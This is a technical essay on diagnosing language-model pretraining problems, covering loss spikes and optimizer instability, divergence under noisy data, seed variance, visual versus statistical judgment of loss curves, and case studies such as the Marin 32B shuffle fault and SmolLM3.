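The best-known evidence on whether bad data cause spikes comes from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in 2022. Its developers saw roughly 20 spikes during training, according to *COPUS*. They went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped some 200 to 500 batches, including those immediately before and during the spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the spike did not recur. When the developers then fed the skipped batches to the model at another point in training, the batches caused no spike.

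The batches alone were therefore not enough to cause a spike, though they may have contributed in combination with the state of the model and optimizer at that moment. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, describes a rule that relies on the same idea. When the training program detected a spike, it skipped the update and mixed the affected data into later batches at random. If the data were harmful in themselves, this would only have delayed the problem, but the report describes steady improvement on benchmarks.

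*K2-Horizon* shows that whether the loss spikes can depend strongly on the state from which training resumes. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. When the team resumed from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without a spike. If the loader supplied the same batches each time, as a replay normally does, those batches could trigger a spike from one starting state and not from another. New spikes soon appeared later in training, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before passing them by rolling back further.

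Molybog and colleagues propose a mechanism for this dependence, based on training runs with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters:

1. In some early layers of a large model, the gradients become much smaller than ε. The constant then dominates the denominator, and the weights in those layers nearly stop moving.
2. Because the weights hardly move and the batches are very large, each layer receives almost the same gradients step after step. The ratio m/√v drifts towards the same size for every weight, about 0.92 in either direction, although ε still keeps the actual updates small.
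3. The rest of the model continues to change. Eventually a rare batch arrives that calls for a revision of the early layers, and their gradients rise above ε.
4. The constant no longer holds the updates back, so all the weights in the layer move by large steps at once. These steps reflect the sign of each gradient and ignore its size, which makes them a poor guide to the direction that lowers the loss. The loss rises, the next gradients are larger still, and a chain reaction follows.
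5. The gradients now vary widely from step to step. This breaks up the pattern from the second stage, and the loss usually falls back.

The change can be abrupt. For example, if a weight's gradient has been steady at 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁸, each update is about 1% of the learning rate. If one batch then raises the gradient to 10⁻⁷, the next update is about 31% of the learning rate with the averaging settings that Molybog and colleagues used.

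This explains why skipping a batch helps, since the optimizer never receives the rare gradient. It also explains why the same batch can be harmless later, when the optimizer is no longer in the vulnerable state. The observations fit the theory reasonably well. In the 546-billion-parameter run, gradients in the early layers surged one step before the loss did. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed neither the characteristic pattern in the updates nor any loss spikes.

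The evidence has gaps. Molybog and colleagues blame Adam partly because all the large runs they knew of had used it, and they acknowledge that confirming this would require a similar experiment with another optimizer. Their theory also does not predict when the loss will fail to recover. This happened at Marin, an open project whose 32-billion-parameter model settled at a different loss after one spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

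The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients, gives little advance warning of a spike. In the largest *K2-Horizon* run, it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, so its rise may have been the start of the spike itself. Replaying the same batches from checkpoints of different ages is more informative. If the spike appears in some replays but not in others, the data alone cannot have caused it.

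### When noisy data make training fail

Many practitioners still suspect the data when training loss spikes. Bekman and Foreman, in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, say that spikes usually come from a pocket of bad data, such as poorly shuffled text or garbage from websites. They add that the batch just before a spike often contains nothing unusual, and that most such explanations are educated guesses.

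Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested the suspicion directly by adding random tokens to clean text, in a fixed proportion throughout each run. They trained models with between 480 million and 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 consecutive steps, which excluded brief spikes.

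None of the 20 runs on clean text diverged at any model size, but many of the runs on noisy text did. Zhang and colleagues found that several features of the noise and the model affected the risk:

- Noise drawn from only five different tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from thousands. How common those five tokens were in ordinary text made almost no difference.
- Inserting random tokens between the real ones did more harm than overwriting real ones.
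- More noise and larger models both raised the failure rate, and extra layers mattered much more than wider ones. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

Chance also played a large part. Four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model had the same 15% noise and differed only in seed. Two diverged and two did not, although one of the latter had spikes from which it quickly recovered. The proportion of noise stayed constant in all four runs, so the start of divergence did not mark a change in the data. A team that searched the batches around that point for a new source of garbage would not have found one, because the noise had been there since the first step.

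Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to distinguish these failures from those caused by too high a learning rate. They used attention logits, the scores a language model computes to decide how much each token should draw on each earlier one. If one score becomes extremely large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token, and training becomes unstable. At step 1,000, high learning rates began to cause divergence once the largest score in a setting exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, divergence began at about 1,800, and the scores stayed below 4,000 even at noise levels where every run failed. If a run fails with a largest score between about 1,800 and 4,000, that suggests noise was the cause. The thresholds were the same for the other model sizes they checked.

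The thresholds are not universal. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work put the learning-rate threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of a longer warm-up. The thresholds also describe settings more reliably than single runs, because a run could exceed the threshold and remain stable even in a setting where other runs failed. The diagnosis applies only to models that can fail in this way. When Zhang and colleagues added a standard step that rescales the vectors behind the scores, no run diverged, even with 70% noise. A model with that safeguard could therefore train on very noisy text without diverging.

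Another limitation is that the noise was artificial, because Zhang and colleagues could not collect enough random text from the web. Real garbage is more varied, often comes in clumps and rarely makes up 15% of a training set, let alone 70%. The runs lasted only 20,000 steps, so failures that take longer to develop would not have appeared. Rare failures could also have been missed, because even if none of 20 seeds diverges, the true failure rate in that setting could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

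### How much the seed changes the loss

A gap between a run's loss and an earlier run's loss may come from the seed alone, as in the Spanish example. The gap can last for the whole run, which makes it look like a lasting change in the data.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the variation between training runs using groups of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order produced almost as much variation as changing both. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found about a third as much variation in a smaller model trained on far more text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models on three separate random samples from the same source, and the choice of sample had little effect on the loss.

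| Source | Model and training text | What differed between runs | Variation in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | Initial weights and data order | Standard deviation 0.0082 |
| | | Initial weights only | Standard deviation 0.0076 |
| | | Data order only | Standard deviation 0.0072 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | Seed | Standard deviation 0.0027 |
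| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, repeated | Random sample of text | Standard deviation 0.0002 to 0.0032 |
| *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* | 124 million parameters | Initial weights only | Average gap 0.011 |
| | | Data order only | Average gap 0.016 |

The last two rows show the average distance between pairs of smoothed training curves, and the other rows show the spread of held-out losses. The amount of variation differs between models, so a team has to measure it in its own setup.

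Thomas tried to improve his 163-million-parameter model by limiting the size of its gradients, which lowered the loss by 0.014. When he later retrained the original version with two new seeds, the losses were 0.018 and 0.038 lower than in the first run, so changing the seed alone lowered the loss more than limiting the gradients had.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing old and new data. Suppose a team trains one model on each, and results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.0082 × √2, or about 0.012 nats, so a gap must exceed about 0.023 nats to be significant at the 0.05 level. With five runs on each side, a gap of about 0.012 nats between the averages would be significant.

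Five runs give only a rough estimate of how much the loss varies between seeds. If the losses are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.0082 is compatible with a true value from about 0.005 to 0.024. At the upper end of that range, even a gap of 0.06 nats between two single runs could be due to the seed.

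## How well people judge change by eye

Someone who looks for a shift in a loss curve is making an informal statistical judgment. The argument against relying on such judgments has four premises:

- The curve is a coarse summary, so a shift may leave no trace in it.
- The noise in the curve can be as large as the effect of the shift.
- Nobody knows how often the observer reports a change when there is none.
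- The observer chooses which part of the curve to examine after seeing it.

The cancellation and dilution examples support the claim that the curve is coarse. The Spanish example supports the claim about noise, since the shift raised the loss by only a third of the noise in a single step. However, coarseness and noise are both faults of the curve, and they would also affect a formal test on the same losses. The other two premises are about the observer.

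An apparent change is less convincing if the analyst chose the window after seeing the curve. Suppose an analyst divides a flat, noisy curve into 20 stretches and tests whether the first half of each differs from the second. With a significance threshold of 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one stretch will show a significant difference although nothing has changed. An analyst who scans the curve and zooms in on the oddest part is also choosing among many comparisons, but without counting them. Running a formal test on that part doesn't help. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) points out that a test is not valid if the analyst tailors it to a pattern already seen in the same data. This problem doesn't arise when the team knows in advance where to look, for example at the step where a new data source came in.

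The observer's false alarm rate is unknown for loss curves, but psychologists have measured it for other graphs.

### Experiments with single-case graphs

In a single-case experiment, a researcher measures one person repeatedly before and after an intervention. For example, the researcher might count a child's daily outbursts before and after a change of classroom. An AB chart plots the measurements in order, with the baseline phase (A) followed by the intervention phase (B). Behaviour analysts have traditionally judged by eye whether the intervention had an effect, and researchers assumed they were cautious in doing so.

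Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, tested that assumption. They generated 27 AB charts from a statistical model, so they knew which ones contained a real effect. The charts combined three effect sizes, three amounts of random variation and three levels of serial dependence (a correlation of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 between neighbouring errors). The judges were 37 students on a postgraduate course in single-case design. Their false alarm rates ranged from 16% to 84% depending on the chart, while they missed between 0% and 22% of the real effects. More serial dependence and more random variation both raised the false alarm rate.

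Serial dependence misleads people because one unusually high measurement lifts the next few, which looks like a lasting change. But the 84% figure is probably too high. Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021), in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence*, point out that it came from a single chart, on which a common statistical model also gives a false alarm. They found that when there was serial dependence, the equation behind the charts created small differences between the phases even without an intervention effect. The students also had one way to answer "no effect" but four ways to report a change, and they could not say how sure they were.

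Bishara and colleagues corrected these faults in two new experiments. Each person judged 80 charts of 20 points, half with an effect and half without. The participants practised on 40 other charts with feedback and earned more money for correct answers. The table shows how often 50 adults recruited online reported an effect in charts that had none:

| Confidence in the answer | No serial dependence | Correlation of 0.3 |
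|---|---|---|
| At least a guess | 33% | 49% |
| At least "probably" | 20% | 34% |
| "Definitely" | 9% | 20% |

A formal test that allows for serial dependence gave false alarms on 10% of the same charts, whether or not the data were serially dependent. Training made little difference to people's judgments. The results were almost the same in the second experiment, which used 46 graduate students, nearly all of whom had taken a course on single-case designs. These students expected to judge 80% of the charts correctly but got 69% right.

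Bishara and colleagues suggest that people compared the average height of the data points before and after the intervention and reported an effect if the difference looked large. On charts with no real effect, this difference had a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the errors were independent and 3.0 points when they were dependent. A person who reported every difference above 2.2 points would therefore give false alarms on about 32% of the charts with independent errors and 46% of those with dependent errors, close to the observed rates.

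A steady trend causes similar mistakes. In *Validity and Judgment Bias in Visual Analysis of Single-Case Data*, Wilbert, Bosch and Lüke (2021) asked 186 first-year education students to judge charts of a child's reading speed. The students saw a non-existent effect in 5% of the charts with no trend, and in 25% of those where reading speed had been rising steadily from the start.

Experts are not clearly better. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single-case graphs*, gave 1,024 simulated charts to five behaviour analysts with doctoral-level certification. The experts' accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. Since 640 of the charts contained an effect, answering "yes" every time would have scored 62.5%. This comparison is a little unfair because the instructions asked for a clear change and some of the effects were small. Still, the expert with the fewest false alarms missed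 the most effects, and the expert with the most false alarms missed the fewest. Lanovaz and Hranchuk also cite studies that found false alarm rates below 5%, but those studies did not report how many real effects the judges missed.

People can also judge the same chart differently. Two people who answered "yes" or "no" by tossing coins would agree half the time. The five experts agreed with each other on 75% of the charts on average. *Interrater agreement between visual analysts of single-case data* (Ninci, Vannest and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 19 articles and found an overall agreement of 76%. An earlier review by Ottenbacher, *Interrater agreement of visual analysis in single-subject decisions*, found 58% agreement across 14 studies with 789 raters, with no difference by experience.

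### From single-case graphs to loss curves

The error rates for these graphs do not apply to loss curves. The graphs had at most 30 points, and the judges knew where any change would begin. A loss curve may have hundreds of thousands of points, which makes a lasting change easier to see, but it usually has no mark showing where a change might start.

The sources of error in these experiments probably also apply to loss curves. A loss curve trends downward for much of training, and smoothing usually raises the correlation between neighbouring points far above the 0.3 that misled people in the experiments. The noise in raw batch losses is closer to independent, so people should be less likely to be misled by correlation when they read an unsmoothed curve.

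No published study appears to measure how accurately people detect distribution shifts in loss curves. The closest work, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests software instead of people. It measured how well language models could predict the rest of a real training run from the first 20%, the settings and the code. The study covered 682 runs and also tested conventional forecasting methods. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, and the best method that only extended the curve scored 0.62. None of the methods reliably identified failing runs in advance.

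When Zhao and colleagues added related runs to the prompt, language models' error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. Related runs show what a normal curve looks like, which an observer with a single curve has to guess. However, predicting a curve is a different task from detecting a shift in the data, and language models may not make the same mistakes as people.

### What the eye does well

Defenders of visual analysis reply that any effect large enough to matter will be visible. Some shifts are visible without a test, such as the jump in the loss when the *K2-Horizon* team changed its data mixture. Bishara and colleagues also accept that people can see very large effects, such as the stock market crash of 1929, without help.

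But people can miss large effects too. The students in the reading study missed a quarter of the real effects, although each was large enough to turn a very weak reader into an average one. The reply also applies better to single-case graphs than to loss curves. A chart of a child's outbursts shows what the intervention is meant to change, so an effect that is small on the chart is also small for the child. In a loss curve, dilution can make a serious problem look small.

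A stronger argument for judging by eye is that a person can notice a pattern nobody specified in advance, while a statistical test is designed to detect a particular kind of difference. In the earlier example, legal boilerplate and poetry replaced news articles without changing the mean loss. If losses within each type of text have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and each batch holds 1,024 examples, the batch-to-batch noise would rise from about 0.016 to 0.035 nats. A test that compared mean losses would miss this change, but an observer could see the loss curve become more than twice as fuzzy.

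Buja and colleagues call it a "missed discovery" when an analyst relies on a planned test and never learns that the data contain some other structure. To avoid this, they keep the human observer and measure the false alarm rate.

### The lineup protocol

The lineup protocol is named after the police lineup, in which a witness tries to pick a suspect out of a group. The analyst generates 19 null plots, which show data produced under the null hypothesis, and hides the real plot among them at a random position. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is one of 20 similar plots, so the chance of picking it is 1 in 20. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05.

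The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what would count as different. Any odd feature can attract attention, but such features can also appear by chance in the null plots, so the false alarm rate accounts for all of them.

Each viewer can take the test only once for a given dataset, because the real plot becomes familiar. Several viewers can provide stronger evidence than one. If five people choose independently and nothing has changed, the probability that two or more pick the real plot is about 0.02. However, people who look at the same 20 plots may notice the same accidental oddity. Their choices are then not independent, and this calculation overstates the evidence. Showing each viewer a fresh set of null plots reduces the problem.

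Buja and colleagues also describe a way to measure one person's false alarm rate, which they call the Rorschach protocol after the inkblot test. The analyst looks at a series of null plots and reports any structure in them, so every report is a false alarm. The analyst must believe that the series may include the real plot, because someone who knows that all the plots are null will be less inclined to report structure.

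One of their lineups used daily returns on shares in the bank HSBC. They made seven null plots by shuffling the order of the days, so picking the real plot out of the eight would give a p-value of 1/8. With returns from 2005 alone, they expected viewers to have trouble finding the real plot, because the size of the daily swings was steady that year. With returns from 1998 to 2005, the real plot showed bursts of large swings in 1998 and 2001 that the shuffled plots lacked.

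*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared lineups with conventional tests. The lineups showed plots of residuals, the gaps between observed values and the predictions of a regression line. In a good model the residuals show no pattern. Li and colleagues simulated data with one of two defects, either a curve that the straight line could not follow or a spread that changed along the line. They collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups from 443 people.

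| Defect | Conventional test rejected | Lineup rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Curved relation | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

The conventional test rejected all but one of the datasets that the lineup rejected. Li and colleagues conclude that the conventional tests are too sensitive, because they often reject a model over defects too slight to matter. Making the tests stricter did not reproduce the viewers' decisions.

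This conclusion depends on which defects count as too slight to matter. The defects were real, so the extra rejections were correct detections. Li and colleagues judged which defects mattered largely by looking at example plots, which favours a visual test. They did not measure how much each defect would harm a later analysis. Their evidence on unspecified patterns is stronger. The usual test for curvature lost much of its power when the curve had many bends, because its recommended setting assumes a simpler shape, whereas the lineup needed no such setting.

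### A lineup of training runs

Shuffling would not work for a loss curve, since it would destroy the downward trend and make the real plot obvious. The null plots have to come from other training runs. For a team that plans to switch to a new data supplier, the procedure could be:

1. Before anyone sees the results, choose a window, such as the 1,000 steps after the switch.
2. Train 19 more models with the same settings but different seeds, using only data from the old supplier.
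3. Plot the same window from all 20 runs, with identical axes and smoothing, and put the real run at a random position.
4. Ask people who have not seen the real curve to pick the one that differs most.

The runs must differ only by chance and, possibly, in the data. If the real run restarted after a hardware failure and the others did not, viewers might pick it for that reason.

The main drawback is that 19 full runs need 19 times the computation of the original. The noise experiments described earlier used 20 seeds per setting, but their largest model had 5.2 billion parameters. Fewer runs give weaker evidence. With five null plots, for instance, one viewer's correct pick has a p-value of 1 in 6.

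It takes less computation to save a checkpoint just before the switch and resume from it 19 times, with a different random selection of old data each time. For a 100,000-step run and a 1,000-step window, this adds only 19% to the computation. Starting all the curves from the same weights also removes much of the variation between seeds. In full runs, that variation could easily hide a small shift, because a lineup controls false alarms but doesn't reduce noise.

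The shortcut fails if the team makes a lineup because it noticed a strange bump. A curve chosen because it looks odd will stand out more often than one time in 20, even if the data never changed. For a fair comparison, the team would have to pick the oddest window from each of 19 complete runs by the same rule, so the shortcut would no longer save any work.

Once the 20 runs exist, the team may not need viewers, because it can calculate each run's mean loss in the window and check where the real run ranks. If nothing has changed, the real run has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest mean, so ranking highest gives the same p-value as a viewer's correct pick. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) notes that in practice nobody would use a lineup where a classical test is available. With training runs, a lineup is mainly useful for finding changes in the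 curve that the team did not think to measure.

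## Comparisons that separate changed data from a changed model

The 19 null plots in a lineup are a reference that shows what the loss looks like when the data stay the same. A formal test also needs a reference, and the p-value does not show whether the analyst chose a suitable one. Suppose the team that tested the share of code draws its reference sample of web documents before removing duplicates and its new sample afterwards. If code files are duplicated more often than other pages, the share of code will differ between the samples, and with enough documents the p-value will be tiny. The test has correctly detected the effect of removing duplicates, but the team wanted to know whether the web crawl had changed.

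A reference can also go out of date. The monitoring program for the largest *K2-Horizon* model compared recent losses with fixed thresholds every 30 minutes. It sent an alert if five consecutive steps had losses above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99. Those thresholds suit the end of the run's first phase, when the loss averaged 0.88. After the switch to a new data mixture, the loss was still about 1.01 at step 50,000, so almost any five consecutive steps around that point would trigger an alert. The K2 team notes that the thresholds need resetting whenever the normal range of the loss changes.

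### Crossing two checkpoints with two datasets

A team can often separate the effect of new data from the effect of learning without any further training. It takes one checkpoint from before the suspected change and one from after it, and scores both on a sample of old data and a sample of new data, without updating the weights. Suppose the mean losses, in nats, are:

| | Old data | New data | Effect of the data |
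|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 2.40 | 2.46 | +0.06 |
| New checkpoint | 2.38 | 2.44 | +0.06 |
| Effect of learning | −0.02 | −0.02 | |

The training loss curve rises from 2.40, the old checkpoint's loss on old data, to 2.44, the new checkpoint's loss on new data. Across each row of the table, the weights are fixed and the new data raise the loss by 0.06. Down each column, the data are fixed and training lowers the loss by 0.02. These two changes are the bracketed terms in the earlier equation, and the curve shows only their sum, a rise of 0.04.

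Measuring the data effect takes more sequences than measuring the learning effect. If the losses of individual sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, as in the Spanish example, two samples of 1,250 sequences each give the data effect a standard error of 0.02, so an effect of 0.06 is three standard errors. The learning effect can be measured more precisely because both checkpoints score the same sequences, and a sequence that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the change in loss between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats across sequences, the standard error is 0.0014. Scoring the checkpoints on different sequences would raise it to about 0.02, which is as large as the learning effect.

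Everything else about the scoring has to match, including the tokenizer and the sequence length. In the later training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the loss averaged 0.65 over the last 100 steps of one stage and 0.51 over the first 100 steps of the next, but the maximum sequence length also rose from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens between the stages. Longer sequences can lower the loss by themselves, because the model has more preceding text to use when predicting each token. A crossed comparison at that boundary would need to score all four combinations at one length.

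Like the loss curve, the comparison misses any shift that leaves the mean loss unchanged.

### When the two effects interact

In the table, the new data cost both checkpoints the same amount. Suppose instead that the new checkpoint has already learned a good deal from the new data and scores 2.41 on it. The data effect is now +0.06 with the old weights but +0.03 with the new ones, while the learning effect is −0.02 on old data but −0.05 on new data. The curve rises by 0.01, which is equally well +0.06 − 0.05 or +0.03 − 0.02. The gap between these accounts is the interaction:

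2.41 − 2.46 − 2.38 + 2.40 = −0.03

No single split is correct, so it is best to report all four losses and use the row that fits the question. The old checkpoint has never trained on the new data, so its row shows how unfamiliar the data were when they arrived. The new checkpoint's row shows how much of that difficulty remains. If learning had brought the new checkpoint's loss on the new data down to 2.40, the training curve would have been flat, even though the loss would still have been higher on the new data than on the old, by 0.06 for the old checkpoint and 0.02 for the new one.

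In an extreme case, a batch can cause a loss spike only when the model is in a particular state. *Every FLOP Counts* attributes spikes to such combinations of data and optimizer state. The spikes near step 199,540 in the *K2-Horizon* run fit this description because they recurred in replays from one checkpoint but not in a replay from an older checkpoint.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) goes further and attributes the spikes to the model's weights and optimizer state alone. In its experiment, the training program skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from recent values and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes returned on later batches. However, the program went back only one or two saved optimizer states, while the K2 team had to go back about 3,500 steps to escape. The experiment shows that removing one batch does not prevent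 later spikes, but the cause could still be an interaction between the data and the model's state.

### Why old training batches are a biased reference

A crossed comparison should use only examples that neither checkpoint has trained on. If the team reuses old training batches, the measured loss will be too low to the extent that the model has learned those examples.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured this effect. It scored fully trained language models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on their own training batches in the original order. All the batches came from the same distribution, so uneven losses meant that a model had retained some batches better than others. The models did about as well on the earliest batches as on text they had never seen, and better on many later ones. In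 one setup, where the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the final model had its lowest loss on batches from before the drop rather than on the most recent ones.

The timing depends mainly on how long each update keeps its influence on the weights. Most large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, by an amount called the weight decay. An update then keeps its influence for roughly

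1 / (learning rate × weight decay) steps

With the settings for the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, this comes to about 98,000 steps, nearly half of the phase. Bergsma and colleagues found that the size of the bias shrinks as a model trains on more tokens per parameter, so it may be negligible in a long run, but a team would have to check.

Even a small bias could distort the results in the earlier example. Suppose the old sample consists of batches used in training just before the old checkpoint. The old checkpoint has memorized them well enough to score 2.37 instead of 2.40. Most of that memorization is gone by the new checkpoint, which scores 2.37 instead of 2.38. The data effect computed from the old checkpoint's row then rises from 0.06 to 0.09, and the learning effect on old data falls to zero.

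The remedy is to set aside a few thousand sequences from each source before training on it. This includes new sources, because the new checkpoint will have trained on the data that arrived after the change.

### Other references and what they rule out

A crossed comparison requires saved checkpoints and untouched samples of both datasets. Other references require less, or answer questions that it cannot:

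| Reference | What the team observes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a fixed held-out set | The loss moves | New examples in the scored data as the cause |
| Loss per source | One source's curve moves | A change in the sources' shares as the only cause |
| Replayed batches | A spike does not recur | The batches as a sufficient cause |
| Two random halves of the same data | The halves differ far less than the old and new data do | Ordinary sampling noise |
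| Repeated seeds | The runs differ far less from each other than from the suspect run | The choice of seed |
| Earlier run at the same token count | The new run keeps pace | A large slowdown compared with the earlier run |

A fixed held-out set can still give confusing results if its format differs from that of the training data. While training an 8-billion-parameter model, Marin periodically lowered the learning rate for a short stretch to check the model's progress. When the team doubled the length of these stretches, held-out losses fell on web text and Wikipedia but rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, even though the training mixture had not changed. In some of the held-out data, every text ended in a space. The training texts did not end that way, and the longer stretches let the model learn this more firmly. Averaging the losses over all the held-out text would have mixed this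 formatting effect with real progress.

Splitting one dataset in half shows how much two samples differ when nothing has changed, but the split has to account for how the data arrive. If documents come in bundles from the same website, a random split divides most bundles between the halves. The halves then resemble each other more than two separately collected samples would, so an ordinary new sample will look like a shift. It is safer to assign whole bundles to one half or the other, or to compare data from two ordinary weeks.

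An earlier run can be a useful comparison even if its model was a different size. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with settings scaled to their size. When the team divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of steps, the four curves nearly coincided. Dividing this way makes the curves meet only at the end, so their earlier agreement is informative. If a fifth run's curve differed from the other four, it would be worth investigating. To make this comparison during training, however, the team would have to estimate the run's final loss.

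A change in how the program computes the loss can shift its value even when the data and model stay the same. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a model with 64 small networks, called experts, in each layer, of which every token uses eight. A load-balancing loss penalizes uneven use of the experts. About halfway through training, the team moved from 32 machines to 16, and this loss dropped noticeably. The program estimated each expert's share of the work from a running average over parts of the batch. With half as many machines, it processed the batch in more successive parts, which made the average more accurate and the penalty smaller. Scoring the same checkpoint on the same batch under both setups would reveal such a change.

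### The Marin 32B shuffle

A data problem caused the spike after which the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model settled at a different level. The spike looked like an instability from which the model had not recovered, and the team had reason to suspect one because the same run had been unstable earlier. Those earlier spikes began around step 70,000 and continued even after the team limited the size of updates, rebuilt the optimizer state and switched optimizers. They disappeared on the same data mixture once the team added QK-Norm, the rescaling step that prevented divergence in Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments. The architecture was therefore the likely weakness, although this did not prove that the data were clean.

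The later problem appeared near step 190,000, during the final stage, when the team was gradually lowering the learning rate. The training loss changed abruptly to a new level and stayed there. This usually happens after a change in the data mixture, but nobody had changed the mixture since the stage began at step 160,000.

The strongest evidence was that the held-out losses stayed stable. If the weights had been damaged enough to change the training loss, the model should also have become worse at predicting held-out text. The training program drew a fixed proportion of examples from each dataset, so the mix of datasets could not have drifted. The remaining possible cause was the order of the examples within each dataset.

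To save memory, the program calculated that order from a formula instead of storing a shuffled list. The example at place x in the training order was number

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

in the dataset, where N is the number of examples, a and b are fixed whole numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor, every example appears exactly once. But the formula moves through the dataset in equal strides, and for some values of a the result is hardly a shuffle. With N = 1,000,000, a = 3 and b = 0, a batch of 8,192 examples would come from one stretch of about 24,600 neighbours. If the files are grouped by website or date, successive batches will then work through one group after another. A large stride may be no better. With a = 500,001, the order begins 0, 500,001, 2, 500,003, 4, so each batch draws on just two slowly advancing stretches.

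The dataset as a whole therefore stays the same while the distribution that supplies each batch changes. For the second attempt, the team went back to step 160,000 and switched to a Feistel shuffle. This method writes an example's number in binary and splits the digits into two halves, L and R. It then repeats the following round several times, with a different key each time:

new L = R

new R = L XOR F(R, key)

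F is a scrambling function. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit, giving 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Each round is reversible, so every example appears exactly once, but neighbours in the dataset usually end up far apart in the training order.

The abrupt change in the training loss did not recur, and the held-out losses improved. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits the new shuffle with fixing the problem completely. The shuffle is the most plausible explanation, but the second attempt does not isolate its effect, because the team also replaced the mathematical data and added a collection of Python code partway through. Scoring batches from before and after step 190,000 with one fixed checkpoint would have shown whether the data accounted for the change in loss. Repeating the stage with only the shuffle changed would have tested whether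 the new shuffle fixed the problem.

Other teams have found similar faults in the order of their data. Kojic and colleagues noticed faint dips in the training loss, 16 in each phase. Their program had sorted the sequences by a code computed from the text, which placed exact duplicates next to each other and at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of the data. The regular spacing of the dips suggested this cause. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a loss that became noisier after a change of data loader. The new loader read long documents from beginning to end, so one low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the sequences in advance.

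### A contaminated benchmark in the same run

A benchmark score revealed a second fault in the first attempt at Marin's final stage. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the model scored 54.7% with the standard prompt, about 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with. Its results looked much more reasonable with a different style of prompt.

The cause was contamination, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. One of the mathematics collections contained a file of GSM8K test problems. The team had already changed its preparation program to drop the file, but the training run used an older copy of the collection still stored on the cluster.

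Contamination usually raises a score, but according to the Marin team it lowered this one because the leaked problems were in a different format. The standard prompt includes short calculation notes inside the worked answers, and the leaked copies left them out. The model had learned the problems without the notes, so it assigned the notes a very low probability and did worse when they were present.

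In the second attempt, the score rose to 69.1%. Some of that gain may have come from the new mathematical data rather than from removing the test problems. The model had also done poorly on MATH, a harder benchmark that the team had no reason to think was contaminated, and its score there rose from 10.4% to 15.3%. The comparison with other models was therefore good evidence that something was wrong, but the team had to inspect the data to find out what. The comparison did not depend on anyone noticing anything odd in the loss, and it revealed a problem that a check for suspiciously high scores alone would have missed.

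### SmolLM3 and a fault present from the first step

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on about 11 trillion tokens. After a series of repairs to the data loading, the run went smoothly for two days. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model, at the same point in training. SmolLM3 scored worse, even though it was larger and had a better data mixture.

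According to the playbook, the loss curve "looked fine". The loss was still falling and the benchmark scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have been. A crossed comparison of two checkpoints would not have helped much, because it would have shown no change in the data and a moderate amount of learning, without indicating that the model should have learned more. The fault had been present since the first step, so the run had no healthy period to use as a reference.

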